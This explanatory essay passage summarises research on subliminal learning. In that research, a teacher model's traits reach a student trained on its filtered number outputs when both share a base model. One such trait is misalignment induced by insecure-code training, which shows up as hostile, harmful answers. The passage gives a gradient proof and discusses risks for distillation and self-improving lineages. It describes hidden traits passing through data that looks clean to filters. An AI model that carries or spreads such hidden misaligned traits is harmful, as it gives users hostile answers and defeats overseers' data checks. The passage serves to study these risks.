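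Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can inherit a trait from another model's outputs even when reading those outputs doesn't reveal it. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

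Harmful traits spread the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, and it became misaligned, giving harmful and hostile answers to ordinary questions. They collected number lists from it and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on those lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

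The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or from models with nearly the same parameters. When the starting models differed, the trait usually didn't pass on. The mathematics explains why. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models start from, and let the teacher's special training move them a small distance $d$, which contains the love of owls along with everything else. On any prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each parameter. A student at $\theta_0$ that learns to match this output takes a small step in the direction $J^\top Jd$. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

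$$d\cdot J^\top Jd=\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step can't have a negative component along $d$, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models' outputs on those prompts differ at all, the student moves towards the teacher and picks up some of the rest of $d$. The argument doesn't hold for a student with different parameters, because its $J$ is different. The proof also covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands.

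A follower that trains its own base model should not pick up hidden traits from the teacher's outputs. Moonshot's K3 doesn't share a starting point with Claude, so it would learn from Claude's text only what the text shows. Many smaller projects do start from the same base model as their teacher. NovaSky's teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and its student, Sky-T1, both came from one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so checking the maths answers would not have removed any hidden trait passed on by the teacher.

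During a takeoff, a leading company might save time by repeatedly improving one model, with each version writing the training data for the next. The teacher and student would then share most of their parameters at each step, so a flaw in one version could pass to its successors through data that looked clean. A rival that trained a different base model on the same data would probably escape the flaw.
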